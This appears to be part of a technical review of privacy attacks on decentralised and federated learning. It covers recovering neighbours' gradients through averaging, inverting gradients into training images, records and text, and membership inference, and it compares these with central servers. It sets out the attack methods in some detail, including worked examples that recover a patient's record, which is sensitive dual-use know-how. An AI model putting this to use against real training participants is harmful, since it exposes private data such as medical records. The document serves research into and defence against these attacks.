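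One graph represents marriages between 15 families in 15th-century Florence. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, most nodes could reconstruct a large share of the others' images, although nodes at the edge of the network did worse. A reconstruction counted as a success if its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was above 10. PSNR measures error relative to the full brightness range on a logarithmic scale, and a value of 10 corresponds to a typical error of about 32% of that range. This threshold is lenient, because a uniform mid-grey square would count as a successful reconstruction of any picture whose pixels typically differ from mid-grey by less than 32% of the range. The reconstructed images in the paper are better evidence than the success rate, because many are clearly recognisable.

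In a harder test, the attacker was at one end of a line of 31 nodes and obtained informative reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images from nodes up to 28 links away. El Mrini and colleagues then switched to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a small convolutional neural network, for which they had to use an existing gradient inversion method. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the reconstructions were accurate for nodes up to 26 links away.

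If every link had a weight of 1/3, the gradient of a node 28 links away would be multiplied by 1/3²⁷, or about one part in 7.6 trillion, when it first reached the attacker's neighbour. The attacker has to undo that factor, which magnifies independent errors in the messages to a similar degree. A steady drift in the gradients is far less harmful. Suppose every gradient on such a line grows by the same amount δ in each round, and the attacker solves the equations from the first 30 messages exactly. Its estimate for a node k links away is then wrong by 1.5k(k − 1)δ, which is 3δ at a distance of two and 1,134δ at a distance of 28. These errors are tolerable if δ is tiny.

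### How much depends on the conditions

A small learning rate makes δ tiny because the parameters, and therefore the gradients, hardly change between rounds. El Mrini and colleagues found that larger rates made accurate reconstruction impossible. Practitioners often train models of this kind at rates a thousand or more times higher than 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. However, many training schedules reduce the rate towards the end, so a network could become vulnerable then. Some variants of decentralised SGD average several times between gradient steps, which makes the attack easier because each gradient stays fixed for several exchanges.

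Having only one example per node helps the attacker. El Mrini and colleagues treat it as a simplification, since other methods can invert gradients that average over several examples. But it also means that a node computes every gradient on the same image. In logistic regression, the part of the gradient for each class is always a multiple of that image, so a change in the model's predictions only rescales it. With random batches from a large data set, the gradient itself changes from round to round, so the noise would be much larger.

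El Mrini and colleagues say that the attack works better when the nodes' parameters are similar, which they say happens if all nodes start from the same parameters or if training is close to convergence. A common start does ensure this, but near convergence the nodes can still differ by about as much as a gradient step, as the previous section showed. If the nodes' parameters had stopped changing completely while their data still pulled them in different directions, P would send the same message in every round, and M would learn nothing from further rounds. The attack therefore needs the nodes' parameters to be similar when recording begins, which a model that has almost stopped improving does not guarantee.

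Knowing W matters more here than in attacks on direct neighbours, because the attackers need the weights along every route to their target. Changing the graph during training does not protect nodes if the attackers know each round's weights. It may expose more nodes, because the attackers will have more neighbours over time.

### Later work

El Mrini and colleagues' attack assumes that gradients stay nearly constant. Yu and colleagues argue that realistic training often violates this assumption, which makes the attack less precise. El Mrini and colleagues also say that the assumption typically fails in real use, but they found that the attack tolerates small violations. Yu and colleagues' attack does not need this assumption or prior knowledge of W, but it recovers exact updates only in the first round, when every node starts from known parameters. In later rounds it can recover a node's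 parameters but not the change made in that round, because this depends on the weights that honest nodes give one another. It also reaches only nodes that have an attacker as a neighbour. The two attacks suit different stages of training, and neither has been shown to recover a distant node's gradient throughout an ordinary training run.

*Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024) is more favourable to decentralisation, but it assumes that an attacker learns only the average gradient of the nodes that are not its neighbours. In its experiments, the attacker had four neighbours and five non-neighbours, and reconstructed images became worse as the graph became sparser. El Mrini and colleagues also found that sparser graphs exposed fewer nodes in plain averaging, but the two studies differ on how much a sparse graph protects distant nodes. When gradients nearly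 repeat, the attacker can often separate them, so the assumption that it learns only their average is too optimistic.

Bellet and colleagues use the knowledge matrix, which they credit to El Mrini and colleagues, for a different purpose and extend it to cover what an attacker knows about any noise the nodes add. They treat each round's gradient as a separate quantity, so their results do not require gradients to repeat from round to round. *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* (2025) analyses what a single node can learn from noisy averaging, but its results on how much one node's data can affect what the observing node sees assume a fixed graph and symmetric weights.

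### Auditing a graph before training

The knowledge matrix depends on W and the attackers' positions but not on anyone's data. El Mrini and colleagues therefore suggest using it to check how much a proposed network would leak before training begins. A designer can build the matrix for each node and each plausible coalition, using as many rounds as there are nodes, and then row-reduce it to find the exposed nodes. Wang and colleagues' theorem gives an equivalent test for a single target. The designer adds a row with a 1 for the target and zeros elsewhere, and the target is exposed if the matrix's rank (its number of independent rows) stays the same.

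The results can differ greatly from those of the test for free gradients. For three of the 256-node graphs in the previous section, with equal link weights and exact arithmetic, one attacker can isolate the following numbers of other nodes:

| Graph | Exposed in every round if gradients are free | Exposed if gradients repeat exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Clique | 255 | 255 |
| Ring | 0 | 255 |
| Eight-dimensional hypercube | 0 | 17 |

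In principle, the ring goes from complete protection to none, though in practice small errors would hide the nodes on its far side. In the hypercube, the 17 exposed nodes are the attacker's eight neighbours and the nine farthest nodes, at distances of seven and eight. For each distance from one to seven, the attacker learns eight different sums of the values at that distance. Eight sums are enough to separate the eight nodes that are seven links away, but not the 28 nodes that are two links away. The hypercube's symmetry keeps the 238 nodes in between hidden, and choosing unequal weights could remove that protection.

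The diagonal of the matrix (KᵀΣ⁻¹K)⁻¹ from the least-squares formula contains the variance of each estimate, so it shows how accurately an attacker could recover each node's gradient, not just which nodes are exposed. These variances also depend only on W, the attackers' positions and the assumed noise. On the line M–P–Q, both P and Q are exposed after two messages. If each gradient step has noise with variance σ², the variance of M's estimate is σ² for P's step and 19σ² for Q's.

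An audit should also account for what an attacker may know from other sources. In a 20-node example from Wang and colleagues, an observer could recover the starting values of only two nodes. When the values of three other nodes became public, the observer could recover four more. The same could happen in a medical network where one site trains on public data, as the Dresden computer did in the breast cancer project. The other sites could compute its gradients and use them to separate the gradients of hospitals with private data.

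## From a recovered gradient to training examples

Once a node has recovered a neighbour's gradient, what it can learn depends mainly on the model and on how many examples went into the gradient. In the easiest case, the node can compute the training example with a single division. In harder cases, it has to search for data that would produce the same gradient, and the search often fails.

### One example and one division

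A linear model computes a score s = ⟨θ, x⟩ for an input x. The loss depends on x only through this score, so the chain rule gives

g = ℓ′(s) x,

where ℓ′(s) is the rate at which the loss rises with the score. This rate is a single number, so the gradient is the input multiplied by a number. An observer who has only g knows the proportions between the input's entries but not their scale.

Most models also have a bias, a parameter that they add to the score without multiplying it by any input. Raising the bias raises the score by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is ℓ′(s). Dividing the gradient for the weights (the other parameters) by the gradient for the bias therefore gives x.

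In logistic regression with classes 0 and 1, ℓ′(s) equals p − y, where y is the true class and p is the probability that the model gives to class 1. Suppose a patient's record is (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the true class is 1 and the model gives it a probability of 0.4. The bias gradient is then −0.6 and the weight gradient is (−0.12, −0.48, −0.30). An observer who divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the record, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The observer also learns the patient's class, because the bias gradient, p − y, is negative only if y is 1.

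The same division works on the first layer of a neural network if that layer is fully connected, meaning that each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a bias. *R-CONV* (Eltaras, Savino and colleagues, 2024) credits the formula to earlier work by Aono and colleagues and notes that one neuron with a non-zero bias gradient is enough. In a later layer, the division returns that layer's input, which is a processed version of the example.

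Convolutional layers, which are standard for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position. The gradient for each weight therefore sums contributions from many positions, and division cannot separate them. Eltaras and colleagues start from the fully connected layer at the end of the network, work backwards to find each position's contribution, and solve the resulting linear equations for the image. The convolutional layer needs enough sets of weights to give as many equations as unknown pixels.

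When a node trains on only one example, x, and the model's first layer is fully connected, taking several gradient steps before sending the update does not protect x. Each step changes a neuron's bias by some amount and its weights by that amount times x, so dividing the total weight change by the total bias change still gives x.

### What remains of a batch

Now suppose the gradient averages over two patients. The second has the record (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and belongs to class 0, and the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.2, so p − y is 0.2. The average weight gradient is (0, −0.20, −0.14) and the average bias gradient is −0.2. Their ratio is (0, 1.0, 0.7), which is 1.5 times the first record minus half the second and matches neither. Because the model outputs a single score, the gradient contains only four numbers, too few to determine two records of three entries each.

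A layer with many neurons gives the observer many such mixtures. The layer is often followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so an example that gives a neuron a negative value contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, point out that a neuron activated by only one example in the batch reveals that example exactly, while a neuron activated by several gives a mixture of them.

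In an untrained network, each example activates about half of the neurons. If examples activate neurons independently, a quarter of the neurons respond to exactly one example in a batch of four. In a batch of 20, only about one neuron in 52,000 does.

*SPEAR* (2024) presents an attack that can recover a whole batch exactly without such neurons. In a batch of b examples, each neuron's gradient is a mixture of the same b inputs. The number of independent mixtures therefore reveals b, but many different sets of inputs could produce the same mixtures. The attack identifies the correct set by using the ReLU, which gives each true input a weight of zero in about half of the mixtures. A wrong candidate almost never has so many zeros.

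The attack picks b − 1 neurons at random and computes the candidate whose weight is zero in all of them. If those neurons were all inactive for the same example, the candidate is correct, and its many other zeros confirm this. Each additional example in the batch roughly halves the chance of picking such a set of neurons. In the tests, the attack recovered 99% of batches of 20 photographs exactly, even at 720 by 720 pixels, in under three minutes per batch. With 200 neurons per layer, the rate fell to 63% for batches of 24.

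*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random picks with a guided search for candidates with many zeros. These are its results on CIFAR-10, where a batch counts as recovered if the average PSNR is above 90, which is close to perfect:

| Neurons per layer | Examples in the batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
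| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

Attackers can therefore recover larger batches from wider layers. Both attacks are passive, but they need a fully connected layer with a ReLU, and they recover the examples themselves only if that layer is the first in the network.

### Searching for data that fit the gradient

Most image models start with convolutional layers, and the usual attack on them is inversion by optimisation. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced this method. The attacker starts with a random dummy image and label and computes the gradient g′ that they produce in the victim's model. The attacker then adjusts the dummy image and label to reduce the squared distance between g′ and the real gradient g, ‖g′ − g‖², while keeping the model's parameters fixed. If the search succeeds, the dummy image ends up close to the real one.

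Zhu and colleagues recovered photographs of faces and house numbers almost perfectly from single-image gradients. They used untrained networks, and they replaced the ReLUs with a smoother function because the search needs second derivatives. They also warn that any participant in decentralised training can steal its neighbours' private data. In the systems they describe, nodes exchange the gradients themselves.

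According to Eltaras and colleagues, Geiping and colleagues made two changes in 2020 that let the method handle larger networks and images. They compared the directions of the two gradients instead of the distance between them, and they added a penalty for large differences between adjacent pixels, which steers the search towards natural-looking pictures. They reported reconstructing small images from batches of up to 100.

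The method assumes that only similar data give similar gradients, but this assumption can fail. In the survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, some other batch produces exactly the same gradient. They expect the search to fail well before that limit in practice.

Most attacks also assume that the attacker knows the labels or can work them out first. With a single example and a standard classifier, the label is easy to work out because only the true class has a negative bias gradient in the last layer, as in the logistic regression example.

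### How far passive inversion gets on images

In another survey titled *SoK*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 107 publications. They conclude that optimisation attacks are not guaranteed to find the right data and are highly sensitive to the set-up. The most vulnerable case is a ResNet, a common type of image network, whose owner sends the gradient of one small batch after a single step.

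Du and colleagues found that such attacks work well for images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. Success also depends on the network. Guo and colleagues found it harder to reconstruct a single image from the gradient of a 50-layer ResNet than a batch of 64 images from the gradient of an 18-layer ResNet.

Repeated labels make the attack harder because images of the same class produce similar gradients. For batches of four CIFAR-10 images, Guo and colleagues report a PSNR of 22.0 (a typical error of about 8% of the brightness range) when all the labels differed and 14.0 (about 20%) when all were the same. A clinic that sees mostly one diagnosis may therefore get some protection, at least against this kind of attack.

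Local steps hinder reconstruction more. Du and colleagues compared real and reconstructed images using LPIPS, a score based on the features a neural network extracts from each image. Lower scores mean closer matches, and the researchers treat any image scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For batches of eight images from CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the score was 0.005 after one local step, 0.040 after two, 0.117 after four and 0.227 after eight. A hospital with thousands of scans would normally take far more than eight steps between exchanges.

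Guo and colleagues also tested several local steps. Even an attacker who knew all the training settings and simulated the steps reached a PSNR of only 11.5 to 15.2, which they call unsatisfactory. El Mrini and colleagues counted a PSNR above 10 as a success in their attack on distant nodes, so all of these reconstructions would have met their standard. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

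Similarity scores can also underestimate or overestimate privacy risk. Carletti and colleagues argue that the scores often underestimate the risk of an approximate reconstruction. Du and colleagues give examples where the scores overestimate it, such as a reconstructed clock with a clear outline but no readable time.

Zhu and colleagues say that their attack can happen at any point in training, but they tested it only on untrained networks. Later experiments contradict this claim for deep image networks. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks throughout 100 rounds of training and succeeded only in the early rounds. For VGG-11, for example, the PSNR stayed below 10 after about round 15. Guo and colleagues found that different images produce more similar gradients in a trained network, which makes it harder for the search to distinguish the right image from others.

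This does not hold for every model. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, inverted gradients from a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and the quality of the reconstructions stayed fairly stable over 900 iterations. In one of *SPEAR*'s tests, training helped the attack. Recovering the input to the fifth layer of an untrained network took 70 minutes per batch and succeeded for 83% of batches, but after 5,000 training steps it took less than a minute and succeeded for over 95%.

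Du and colleagues describe passive inversion as constrained, fragile and easy to defend against, which is fair for deep convolutional networks and several local steps. They also write that a passive attacker using equations can reconstruct only a single image from a shallow network, but the results of *SPEAR* and *SPEAR++* contradict this for fully connected layers.

Those attacks help less if the fully connected layer comes late in the network. *SPEAR* recovered the input to the first fully connected layer of VGG16, a convolutional network, almost perfectly for batches of 16. The photographs reconstructed from that input had an LPIPS of 0.36, which is better than the 0.56 that Geiping and colleagues' method achieved alone but still a poor match.

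### Tables, text and large models

Tabular records are more exposed than photographs because the networks trained on them often start with a fully connected layer. On batches of 16 records from Adult, a standard census dataset, *SPEAR* recovered every categorical entry, such as occupation, and its average error on numerical entries was 20. An earlier attack designed for tables recovered 97% of the categorical entries, with an average numerical error of 4,923. Much of the published doubt about how well inversion works comes from image experiments, so it offers little reassurance to hospitals that train on lab results.

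Text leaks in a different way. Language models look up each word or part of a word in a table, which gives a list of numbers called an embedding. Zhu and colleagues note that only the words in the training text produce gradients in this table, so these gradients reveal which words occurred but not their order. To recover whole sentences, they optimised dummy embeddings and then replaced each with the closest word. On BERT, a language model from 2018, they recovered three sentences from a conference website almost word for word.

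Newer attacks exploit the finite number of possible words. *SPEAR++* describes methods that check candidate pieces of text against the gradient and discard those that cannot have contributed to it, which allows exact recovery from larger batches. Du and colleagues doubt that this threatens large language models. They point out that most text attacks target classifiers rather than models that generate text, and that GPT-3's training used batches of up to 3.2 million tokens (words or parts of words).

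Fine-tuning a large model on a small private data set is a more realistic risk, because the batches are much smaller. Participants often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Guo and colleagues attacked vision transformers, a type of large image model, using only the gradients of these matrices. They reconstructed small images fairly well but failed on large ones. Larger models leaked more, probably because their additional matrices are larger.

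### What a neighbour has to work with

Most of these experiments assume a server that has the exact gradient and parameters. Pasquini and colleagues point out that, under the same training set-up, a neighbour who recovers the gradient exactly gets the same result as a server. The results therefore also apply to an observer who receives from all of the victim's neighbours. Other observers may have only estimates of the gradient and of the parameters at which the victim computed it.

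The division for linear layers uses only the gradient, so errors in the parameters do not affect it. Inversion by optimisation also uses the parameters, and if they are wrong, even the true data give a somewhat different gradient. A rough calculation suggests that this difference is usually smaller than the error in the recovered gradient itself. If the observer uses its own parameters in place of the victim's and the two differ by Δ, the recovered gradient is wrong by Δ/η. The gradient of the true data changes by about Δ times the curvature of the loss, and stable training generally requires a curvature below 2/η. With η = 0.01 and a curvature of 10, the recovered gradient is wrong by 100Δ, while the gradient of the true data changes by about 10Δ.

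Two papers measured how much error in the gradient an inversion can tolerate. Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the gradients of untrained networks. The attack still worked at a variance of 0.0001, produced visibly flawed reconstructions at 0.001, and failed above 0.01. Yu and colleagues' 2024 paper studies a type of decentralised training that does not use plain averaging. There, random starting values disguise each node's gradient, and a variance of 0.00001 in these values was enough to make a reconstructed handwritten digit hard to recognise.

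The thresholds differ by a factor of about a thousand, so neither is a general rule. The noise has to be judged against the size of the gradient, which depends on the model and the stage of training.

Small gradients make it harder for the attacker to recover a record accurately. For the patient in the first example, if each entry of the weight gradient is wrong by 0.001 and the bias gradient is −0.6, each entry of the recovered record is wrong by less than 0.002. Later in training, the model might give the correct class a probability of 0.99, which makes the bias gradient −0.01. The same error then shifts every entry by 0.1.

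However, a model does not fit all its examples equally well. Suppose the first patient is unusual and still has a factor of −0.6, while the second now has a factor of only 0.01. Dividing their average gradients gives (0.193, 0.807, 0.507), which is almost exactly the first patient's record. With linear models, late training therefore protects typical examples better than unusual ones, even within a batch.

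An observer may also be able to remove a steady error by comparing two rounds. Yu and colleagues show that, in logistic regression with one example per node, the difference between two successive gradients is also a multiple of the example, so dividing the weight difference by the bias difference recovers the example exactly. This suggests a way to handle a neighbour whose parameters the observer can't see in ordinary decentralised SGD. If those parameters barely change between rounds, they cause nearly the same error in both recovered gradients, and subtracting one gradient from the other mostly cancels it. But gradient differences shrink as training settles, and with Yu and colleagues' small neural network, reconstructions from them became much worse in later iterations.

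If an observer can recover only the sum of several nodes' gradients, inverting that sum is like inverting the gradient of a larger batch. *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) tested this on a simulated network of 50 nodes with one image each. Reconstructions worsened steadily as the number of nodes in the sum rose from one to 16, and were especially poor when two of the nodes had images of the same class.

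For deep image networks, a neighbour usually has the best chance of reconstructing training examples from the first exchange that depends on the victim's data. If all nodes start from the same parameters, that exchange reveals the exact gradient, and the network is still untrained, which is when inversion by optimisation works best. Many local steps before that exchange would make the attack much harder. Starting from a pre-trained model may also make it harder, but the neighbour would still have the exact gradient and parameters.

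## Membership inference from neighbours' models, and the comparison with a central server

A node can learn about its neighbours' data without recovering any gradient. Until the network reaches consensus, each node's model fits that node's own examples better than it fits those of distant nodes. A neighbour that receives the model can run it on a patient's scan, for example, and unusually high confidence in the diagnosis suggests that the scan was in the node's training data.

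### The local signature

Pasquini and colleagues illustrate this with five nodes in a line, each of which gives equal weight to its own model and to each neighbour's. The second node's update enters the first node's average with a weight of 1/2. The fifth node's update has to pass through three other averages first, so it arrives with a weight of only 1/54. When the researchers ran the first node's model on every node's training data, the loss was higher for nodes farther along the line.

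Repeated averaging eventually spreads each update across the network. But nodes produce new updates every round, and each update starts out concentrated around the node that computed it. Under the step-first rule, a node also sends its model right after fitting it to its own data, before averaging dilutes the effect of that data.

A model's loss on training data can identify its owner. Betmezoğlu (2025), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models*, describes a "linkability" attack by a node that has copies of its neighbours' training sets. The node matches each model it receives to the set on which that model has the lowest loss.

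### A threshold on confidence

Pasquini and colleagues test for membership with a score that is low when a model is confident and correct. If p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c, and y is the true class, the score is

−(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ_{c≠y} p_c log(1 − p_c).

Suppose the model sorts scans into benign and malignant, and a scan is malignant. If the model gives "malignant" a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.005. At a probability of 0.6 the score is 0.41, and at 0.05 it is 5.7. Ordinary entropy, which measures only how unsure the model is, is the same at 0.95 and 0.05. The attacker guesses that an example was in the training set if its score falls below a threshold.

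The researchers ran the test on equal numbers of members and non-members and subtracted 0.5 from its accuracy, so 0 is no better than guessing and 0.5 is a perfect attack. They also chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, which an attacker could not do without already knowing some of the answers. Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024) use the same score in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* and describe the result as an upper bound. Carevic, Sharma and Pires put a threshold on the loss instead in *Fighting Against Attacks on Decentralized Learning Systems with Dynamic Topologies* and call the result a lower bound. Both descriptions are reasonable, because no attacker could choose a better single threshold for the same score, but an attack that uses more information might do better.

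An attacker can also infer membership without the victim's data. In Betmezoğlu's attack, the attacker trains "shadow" models on similar data, records their responses to examples they were and were not trained on, and trains a classifier to distinguish the two.

### Vulnerability during training

Pasquini and colleagues trained ResNet20, a small image network, on the photograph datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10, giving each node an equal random share of the data. They connected the nodes in tori (grids whose edges wrap around so that every node has four neighbours), random graphs in which every node had the same number of neighbours, or a 32-node social network with an average of 5.74 neighbours per node. In each of 16 runs, they picked a random attacker and measured how well it could identify its neighbours' training examples.

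For comparison, they gave a participant in federated learning the same task, using the global model it receives from the server. The two systems learn at different speeds, so the researchers compared them at equal levels of overfitting, measured as the gap between the accuracy of the network's average model on the training data and on new data.

When this gap was close to zero, the federated participant learned almost nothing, but a decentralised node could already identify some of its neighbours' examples, because individual models can overfit even when their average does not. Vulnerability rose with overfitting and distance from consensus. Once the nodes reached consensus, it approached the federated level, since a neighbour's model then contained no more information about that neighbour's data than the shared model did.

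How soon this happens depends on the training schedule. Pasquini and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold after 200, 350 and 450 rounds to speed up consensus, but they did not do this in the federated system. A network that keeps a high learning rate may stay vulnerable for longer, because differences between the nodes' models tend to grow with step size.

Adding nodes without adding neighbours also increased vulnerability, as did letting each node take two or three local steps per round. Local steps therefore help membership inference by strengthening the local signature, even though they hinder gradient inversion. Experiments on film reviews gave similar results to those on images.

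### Subtracting the other neighbours

An attacker can sharpen the signature by removing what the victim's model has in common with the others. Let k be the number of models the attacker has in a round, including its own. If m_v is the victim's model and m̄ is the average of the other k − 1, Pasquini and colleagues estimate the victim's own contribution as

k·m_v − (k − 1)·m̄ = m_v + (k − 1)(m_v − m̄).

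The right-hand side shows that the attacker exaggerates the difference between the victim's model and the others. On a torus, k is 5. If one of the victim's parameters is 1.2 and the same parameter averages 1.0 in the other models, the estimate is 1.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.0. The attacker then runs the membership test on the exaggerated model.

Unlike exact gradient recovery, this subtraction needs only one round of messages and no knowledge of the graph, but its estimate is rough. Far from consensus, the few models the attacker receives represent the network poorly, and the test often worked better on the victim's unaltered model. Closer to consensus, the subtraction isolated the victim's contribution much better, and vulnerability rose sharply. At full consensus, the difference is zero and the subtraction changes nothing. An attacker can measure how far apart its neighbours' models are and choose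 the better method.

### Few neighbours or many

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no graph protects participants from one another as well as federated learning does. When nodes have few neighbours, updates spread slowly and each model reveals more about its owner. In random graphs of 36 nodes, raising the number of neighbours from 3 to 6, 12 and 24 made each neighbour's model less vulnerable. But a node with 24 neighbours receives eight times as many models as a node with three, and is more likely to receive everything that enters a neighbour's average. If all nodes are linked, each model no longer reflects its owner more than the other nodes, but every node receives what a federated server would receive.

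Their measurements support the first half of the dilemma more directly than the second. They averaged vulnerability over the attacker's neighbours, so the results do not show whether an attacker with more neighbours learns more in total.

The number of links is also only a rough guide to privacy. *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* compares networks with ten nodes and 15 links each. When attackers took over the best-connected nodes first, membership inference succeeded more often in networks that relied on a few hubs than in those where most nodes had a similar number of links.

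The paper's explanation is that losing a hub splits the honest nodes into small groups. Any protocol that gives every node the exact sum of all gradients also lets the attackers work out the sum for each group. In a group of m honest nodes, the information this reveals about one node's gradient is roughly 1/(2(m − 1)), so small groups leak more. Such a protocol reveals at least this much, and ordinary decentralised SGD also shows the attackers their neighbours' individual models.

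### Mixing without more neighbours

Touat and colleagues looked for ways to weaken the local signature by mixing models faster. They simulated 150 nodes (60 for CIFAR-100) that wake at different times, and trained on three image datasets and Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records. In the basic protocol, a node averages each incoming model with its own as soon as it arrives, trains, and later sends its model to one random neighbour. In their alternative, send-all-merge-once, a node stores incoming models until it wakes, averages them all, trains, and sends the result to every neighbour.

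They also compared fixed graphs with changing ones, in which a node swaps places with a random neighbour each time it wakes. The ranges below cover the four data sets. The last column gives the share of members that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags at most 1% of non-members.

| Setting | Best test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Members identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five neighbours, basic protocol | 29.9–82.6% | 63.5–94.1% | 3.7–15.7% |
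| Five neighbours, send-all-merge-once | 35.4–88.4% | 62.7–92.9% | 3.7–16.1% |
| Two neighbours, fixed graph | 15.8–76.4% | 72.0–98.8% | 2.0–91.8% |
| Two neighbours, changing graph | 30.4–80.9% | 67.0–94.6% | 2.0–20.3% |

The new protocol improved the models more than it improved privacy, and it requires more messages. Changing the graph made a much larger difference. Attack accuracy was high throughout, partly because each node made three to ten passes over its small data set whenever it trained.

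A standard result about averaging helps to explain the effect of changing the graph. If all nodes average at once with symmetric weights, each round multiplies their distance from the mean by at most λ, the second-largest eigenvalue of W in absolute value. In a ring of 150 nodes with equal weights, λ is about 0.9994, so the slowest-fading disagreement takes nearly 1,200 rounds to halve, but Touat and colleagues trained for only 250 or 500. A random graph in which every node has two neighbours is also usually several separate rings. Unless the fixed graphs were chosen to be connected, some of their nodes could never have influenced one another. The comparison at two neighbours is therefore unusually favourable to changing graphs. With more neighbours the advantage shrank, although on CIFAR-10 a changing graph with ten neighbours still did about as well as a fixed one with 25.

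A graph can mix fast without overlapping neighbourhoods. In the eight-dimensional hypercube from the earlier sections, λ is 7/9 with equal weights, so disagreement halves in under three rounds. The hypercube also has no triangles, so no single node can isolate a neighbour's gradient in every round if gradients vary freely. The dilemma is therefore less strict than Pasquini and colleagues suggest, but it remains, because an attacker in a hypercube can still get a rough estimate by subtracting its other neighbours' models.

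In a changing graph, a curious node receives models from more neighbours over time, and the membership test needs only one message from each. Touat and colleagues' experiments do not capture this added risk because their attacker sees every node's model. They measured how much the models reveal, not how many of them a curious node would receive.

Some individuals can also be much more exposed than average. To test the worst case, the researchers planted mislabelled examples, which a model can fit only by memorising them. The attack identified up to 100% of these in some settings. Changing the graph usually gave only slightly more protection, although it gave much more on Purchase100.

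### When nodes hold different kinds of data

Institutions rarely have random shares of the same data. On Purchase100, Touat and colleagues gave nodes different mixes of classes, which lowered the best test accuracy from 77.4% to 52.4% in the most uneven case and made the models more vulnerable to membership inference throughout training. Changing the graph only partly offset this.

Carevic and colleagues gave most nodes images from only two of CIFAR-10's ten classes. In their network of 96 nodes with four neighbours each, vulnerability to membership inference started high and fell during training, whereas it tends to rise when nodes have random shares of the data. Changing the graph every round lowered it further.

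However, their test does not measure membership alone. The members came from a node's two classes, but the non-members came from all ten. An attacker could label every image from those two classes a member and every other image a non-member. That rule would be right about all the members and about 80% of the non-members, which gives an accuracy of 90%, or 0.8 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. The early vulnerability may therefore reveal more about which classes a node holds than about which images it trained on. The classes could still be sensitive, for example if they revealed which diseases a clinic treats.

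Sending less of the model does not necessarily help either. Betmezoğlu had each node split its parameters into chunks and send a different chunk to each neighbour, and found that this made membership inference easier, probably because nodes average only the parameters they receive, so their models mix more slowly. *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (2024) reports that a system that also hides who sent each chunk gave better protection than the baselines.

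### The dispute over central servers

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that decentralisation tends to reduce privacy. Two papers with overlapping authors, *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* and the 2024 paper by Yu and colleagues, reach the opposite conclusion. The three papers compare different things:

| Paper | Decentralised method | Observer | Central comparison | Main measure |
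|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Decentralised SGD | One node | A participant, and separately the server | Success of attacks on neighbours |
| *Re-Evaluating Privacy* | Repeated averaging of gradients | One node | A server that sees every gradient | Information about gradients, averaged over all other nodes |
| Yu and colleagues | Optimisation with secret random starting values | Colluding nodes and an eavesdropper | The same observers, who see every gradient | Information about training data |

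*Re-Evaluating Privacy* measures leakage by mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. In its main theorem, a neighbour's gradient counts as fully revealed and a non-neighbour's as not revealed. A decentralised node's average leakage, as a fraction of the server's, is then the share of node pairs that are linked. In a network of ten nodes with four neighbours each, this is 4/9, or 44%.

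This is consistent with Pasquini and colleagues' point that decentralisation multiplies the number of observers. A single observer learns less than a server would, but each node in that network reveals its gradient to four others instead of to one server. Across the network, nodes receive 40 gradients from one another, while a server would receive ten.

Treating non-neighbours as perfectly safe also overstates their privacy, because the paper's nodes average their gradients repeatedly, which exposes them to El Mrini and colleagues' attack on plain averaging.

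*Re-Evaluating Privacy* makes two objections to Pasquini and colleagues' work. The first is that they assume an honest server and attackers who can see all of a victim's neighbours, although people often choose decentralised learning because they have no server they trust. This objection is only partly right, because Pasquini and colleagues also consider a curious server, and their membership experiments do not require the attacker to see all of a victim's neighbours. The second objection is that they rely on a single, unreliable membership test. *Re-Evaluating Privacy* reports inconsistent results from running two tests on both systems. Pasquini and colleagues expected stronger tests to raise vulnerability in both systems without changing the gap much, but the inconsistent results are a reason to doubt its exact size.

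The secret random starting values that mask gradients in Yu and colleagues' algorithms, ADMM and PDMM, belong to extra variables that neighbours exchange to push their models towards agreement. The theorem shows that observers learn no more than they would in a central system where they can read every gradient. If the starting values have no randomness, the guaranteed advantage disappears. The result therefore says little about decentralised SGD, which has no such mask. (Yu and colleagues argue that a central system could not use the same mask, because it requires at least as many links as nodes.)

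The centralised baseline is also weak. Yu and colleagues assume that encrypting every message adds too much overhead, so an eavesdropper can read the gradients on their way to the server. With ordinary encryption, only the server would see individual gradients, and colluding participants would see only the average. Even against the weaker baseline, decentralised learning loses its privacy advantage for logistic regression, or if all nodes but one collude. For neural networks, their membership tests did find less leakage in the decentralised system. They say their results probably differ from those of Pasquini and colleagues because the two studies consider different algorithms and adversaries, and they caution against comparing the results directly.

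Most of the dispute is therefore about whom the participants distrust. If hospitals worry mainly about one another and have a server they all trust, the evidence favours using the server. *Re-Evaluating Privacy* also supports this, finding that a central server that can see only the sum of the gradients leaks the least of the four arrangements it ranks. If the hospitals worry mainly about the server, decentralised SGD removes the one party that sees everyone's updates, but each hospital must then trust its neighbours with a model that fits the hospital's own patients unusually well.

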